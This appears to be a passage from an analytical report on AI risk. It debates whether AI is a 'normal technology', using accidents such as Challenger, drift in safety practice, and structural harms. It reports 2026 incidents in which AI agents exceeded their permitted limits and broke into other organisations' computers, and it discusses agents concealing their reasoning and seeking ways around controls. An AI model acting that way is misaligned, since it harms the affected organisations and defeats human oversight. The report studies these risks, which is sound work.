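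Organisations also can't limit tools they don't know their staff are using. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 cases of software being used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as who will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as a sign of caution. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that these cases cover only the most careful adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

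Most of these people started using a chatbot without waiting for their hospital or law firm to buy a system, test it and train them. The chatbot had no authority to treat a patient or file a lawsuit, so in one sense a person remained in control. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that some of these users will accept bad advice, and an employer who doesn't know about the chatbot can't check how often this happens.

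During tests in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their permitted limits, and some broke into other organisations' computers. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* by revising part of their argument. They wrote that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

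This concession is important because the argument that systems must first prove themselves in less critical settings works only if the tests can't do much harm, and in this case the harm happened during the tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI didn't use those methods well enough. Kapoor and Narayanan still consider control an unsolved problem, and they call for more research, better tools and changes within companies to ensure staff use them.

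Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as failures of alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. They expect such failures to become more damaging as agents get better at concealing their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan support some alignment work but think extra money would achieve more if companies spent it on control. The disagreement matters because external limits are enough only if they hold against an agent that is looking for ways around them, a problem that doesn't arise with the safety trip on a petrol tank.

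### Competition between companies

Companies have often competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American clothing factories, mines and early aviation as examples, along with the steamboat and meatpacking firms mentioned earlier. They say such races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. They add that aviation has held AI to its existing safety standards instead of lowering them.

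They are less worried about races between countries because an accident mostly hurts the country where it happens. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and that accidents turned the public in many countries against nuclear power. But software faults can cross borders more easily than most industrial accidents. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, disabled computers around the world.

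*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The leaders were talking about the pace of development, not about dropping particular safeguards, and companies have an incentive to blame rivals for their own decisions. Still, their statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves companies free to be careful.

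McKee argues that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody can say no. On this account, an organisation has control only if someone can notice when things go badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. The Patriot crews of 2003 could have held their fire, but they had little way to detect the computer's mistake.

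McKee also gives a reason to think that some organisations can act alone. Of fifty older mechanisms for controlling decisions, almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. A laboratory could start by publishing how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building got faster while checking didn't, outsiders could see that the laboratory was either falling behind on its checks or doing fewer of them.

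Kapoor and Narayanan now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how these companies govern themselves, to end a culture of moving fast and breaking things. In their original essay, they already supported regulation but expected market forces to have more effect.

### How limits loosen without a decision

Competition can also weaken safeguards without anyone deciding to remove them. This can happen through drift, the gradual loosening of safety practice when departures from the rules bring no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

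Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas wasn't supposed to damage the O-rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They investigated, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and kept flying. They came to see similar damage on later flights as normal, and when it got worse, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

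On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the cold might stop the boosters' seals from working. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, explain that engineers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but by then those who objected had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

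Only 24 shuttle flights had come before this one. By the rule for clean records, 24 successes are consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 8 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000, a figure that the record of past flights couldn't justify.

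The managers followed NASA's procedures and believed the launch was safe, and Vaughan didn't think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. This is a serious problem for the optimistic argument, because penalties have much less effect on people who have gradually stopped seeing a risk than on people who can see and weigh it. Similarly, staff at Buncefield had coped with a sticking gauge 14 times before it stuck again and the tank overflowed.

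Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of drift and argue that all of them are present at AI companies:

| Cause | Earlier example | At AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times | Companies race each other, and the US competes with China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles survived damage to their seals | Models pass their tests and do no visible harm after release |
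| Information that doesn't reach those who could act | Operators at Three Mile Island handled faults informally | Safety teams report problems but may be unable to stop a release |
| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing's staff did much of the certification of the 737 MAX for the FAA | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters partly because they were well documented, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. The 737 MAX illustrates weak oversight better than drift, because MCAS was new when the aircraft entered service and had no long record of harmless deviations to reassure anyone. Perrow used Three Mile Island to argue that some accidents are inevitable. Barkett and colleagues use it to show how informal habits replaced procedures, and they regard the two readings as compatible.

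The paper also acknowledges that its evidence about AI companies is inconclusive, since "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies in protest, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but an organisation that was learning from experience might also revise its policies. AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although the paper argues that awareness won't help if the incentives stay the same.

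Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company that changes its safety policy is learning or drifting. It is probably learning if the changes come mainly after new evidence about risks, and probably drifting if they come mainly after a rival releases a product and make the wording more permissive. Anyone could try this with the published versions of these policies, but Barkett and colleagues leave it to future work.

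Their main remedy is to restore the original burden of proof, so that a company would widen a release only with positive evidence that the system was safe. The people who could stop a release would not report to the managers who wanted it. This is closer to the safety case for a chemical plant than to how companies usually release software.

### Whether a narrow system could cause a catastrophe

Organisations can learn from a failure only if enough of them survive it. Kapoor and Narayanan think the 2026 incidents support their view that dangers appear gradually. The agents' behaviour became public, and drew a fierce reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The incidents are evidence that dangers can give early warning, but Knight Capital and NORAD had early warnings too.

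Whether a narrow system could cause a catastrophe depends on how the word is defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses it for harm that affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. That is about 800 million people, far more than any accident described in this report affected, and nearly 2,000 times the number who received unlawful Robodebt demands.

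A narrow system would need at least one of three conditions to do harm on this scale:

- It has a link to something highly destructive. The American computers that produced false nuclear alarms had simple jobs, but bomber crews responded to their output.
- It acts faster than anyone can correct it, as automated trading programs do.
- Many organisations depend on it, as they did on CrowdStrike's security software.

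Speed and dependence have both caused large losses, but people recovered from most of them because they could cancel trades or repair computers. The harm could be far worse if an automated system controlled electricity or water across a continent and people couldn't restore service for months. A nuclear launch could be far worse even without those conditions, because nobody can undo it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that fairly limited systems can be hard to control when organisations use them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions. But they insist that a claim of permanent disaster needs separate evidence that the initial fault would spread, that people would fail to stop it, and that recovery would fail. Human extinction would require still more, because people live in many places and some could adapt even to an unprecedented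 disaster.

Dependence on a shared system also reduces the chance to learn. Suppose 1,000 water companies each run their own control software, and each company's software fails on one day in 1,000. On an average day one company fails, its neighbours can help, and the industry gets about 365 small failures a year to study. If all 1,000 companies run the same program and it fails on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failed company a day, but all the companies fail on the same day, about once every three years.

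Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this exception. They imagine an AI agent that runs on almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale. The company responsible might go bankrupt, but that would not make up for the loss of much of civilisation. They consider such concentration a bigger problem than accidents themselves, and recommend spreading AI across many organisations.

Their argument excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover the most destructive link, which is to nuclear weapons. Even if they are right about every civilian industry, that link would remain the clearest way for a narrow system to cause a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project counts the military, AI laboratories and government as the three groups whose use of AI matters most. The US is trying to speed up military adoption through the memorandum NSPM-11.

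### Acting before the first failure

Waiting to learn from the first failure is a bad policy if that failure could be catastrophic. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that AI's risks are hard to predict from earlier technologies, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that such measures have serious drawbacks: they restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies that aren't directly responsible for it, and often bypass normal democratic procedures.

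They compare AI to nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. In their view, AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are well known and rival countries can catch up within months.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means building defences throughout society so that it can withstand failures and attacks. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, and warn that further delay could force governments into harsher and less effective restrictions. They also point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI carefully. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is protected whether a fault or a hacker disables its computers, but resilience helps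 much less with harm that nobody can reverse.

### Harm from many bounded systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that even extremely capable AI could be kept bounded if it took the form of many separate services instead of one general agent with its own long-term goals. Each service would do a defined task with limited time and resources, and some would help develop or check others.

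For example, a city that wanted a new hospital could get designs from one service, have a second test them for fire safety and a third estimate the cost, and then choose a plan itself. Together the services might do everything a single powerful agent could, but none of them would be trying to get a hospital built. This would extend the approach of the petrol tank to much more advanced technology.

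Companies have only partly taken this approach. They sell general-purpose agents because customers find it convenient to use one system for many tasks. A customer can still limit such an agent to a narrow job, but that limit depends on each customer's settings, whereas Drexler's services would be narrow by design.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that harm can build up even if every system stays within its bounds. They said that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risks, which arise when a technology changes people's situation and incentives. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a war even if the trains ran properly.

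Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classified AI risks in 2023 by who would be responsible for them. In one category, many people build the systems and no one in particular is to blame for the result. The Flash Crash is a real example. They also imagine companies that automate more and more of their management and trade mainly with one another, until the economy no longer provides what people need and nobody can change its course.

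Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic systems until a shock can bring them down. Grey and Segerie make a similar distinction and stress that accumulative harm doesn't require any single AI system to behave badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think inequality, job losses, surveillance and the erosion of trust deserve more attention than a sudden takeover. But they say Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile actors, while their own worry is about people and companies pursuing their ordinary interests. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

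Drexler's proposal and the structural arguments can both be right, because the proposal addresses the danger of one system escaping control, while the arguments concern the combined effect of systems that stay under control. After the Flash Crash, exchanges could introduce trading pauses for single shares across the whole market because they and their regulators had authority over everyone trading there. No one has comparable authority over rival armies or the world economy.

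The evidence for these arguments is uneven. The Flash Crash happened, but the market recovered within the hour. The fully automated economy is only a scenario, and nobody has seen accumulated harm from automation bring down a society. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they can realistically take those decisions back.

An organisation can test whether it can still work without its automation by turning it off for a day. Bainbridge wanted operators to do this for a short time in every shift. Amazon's engineers managed it in 2025, but only after repairing some of their own tools. Regular practice would reveal such problems earlier, but each session would cost money and usually end without incident, so managers under pressure would be tempted to hold them less often.
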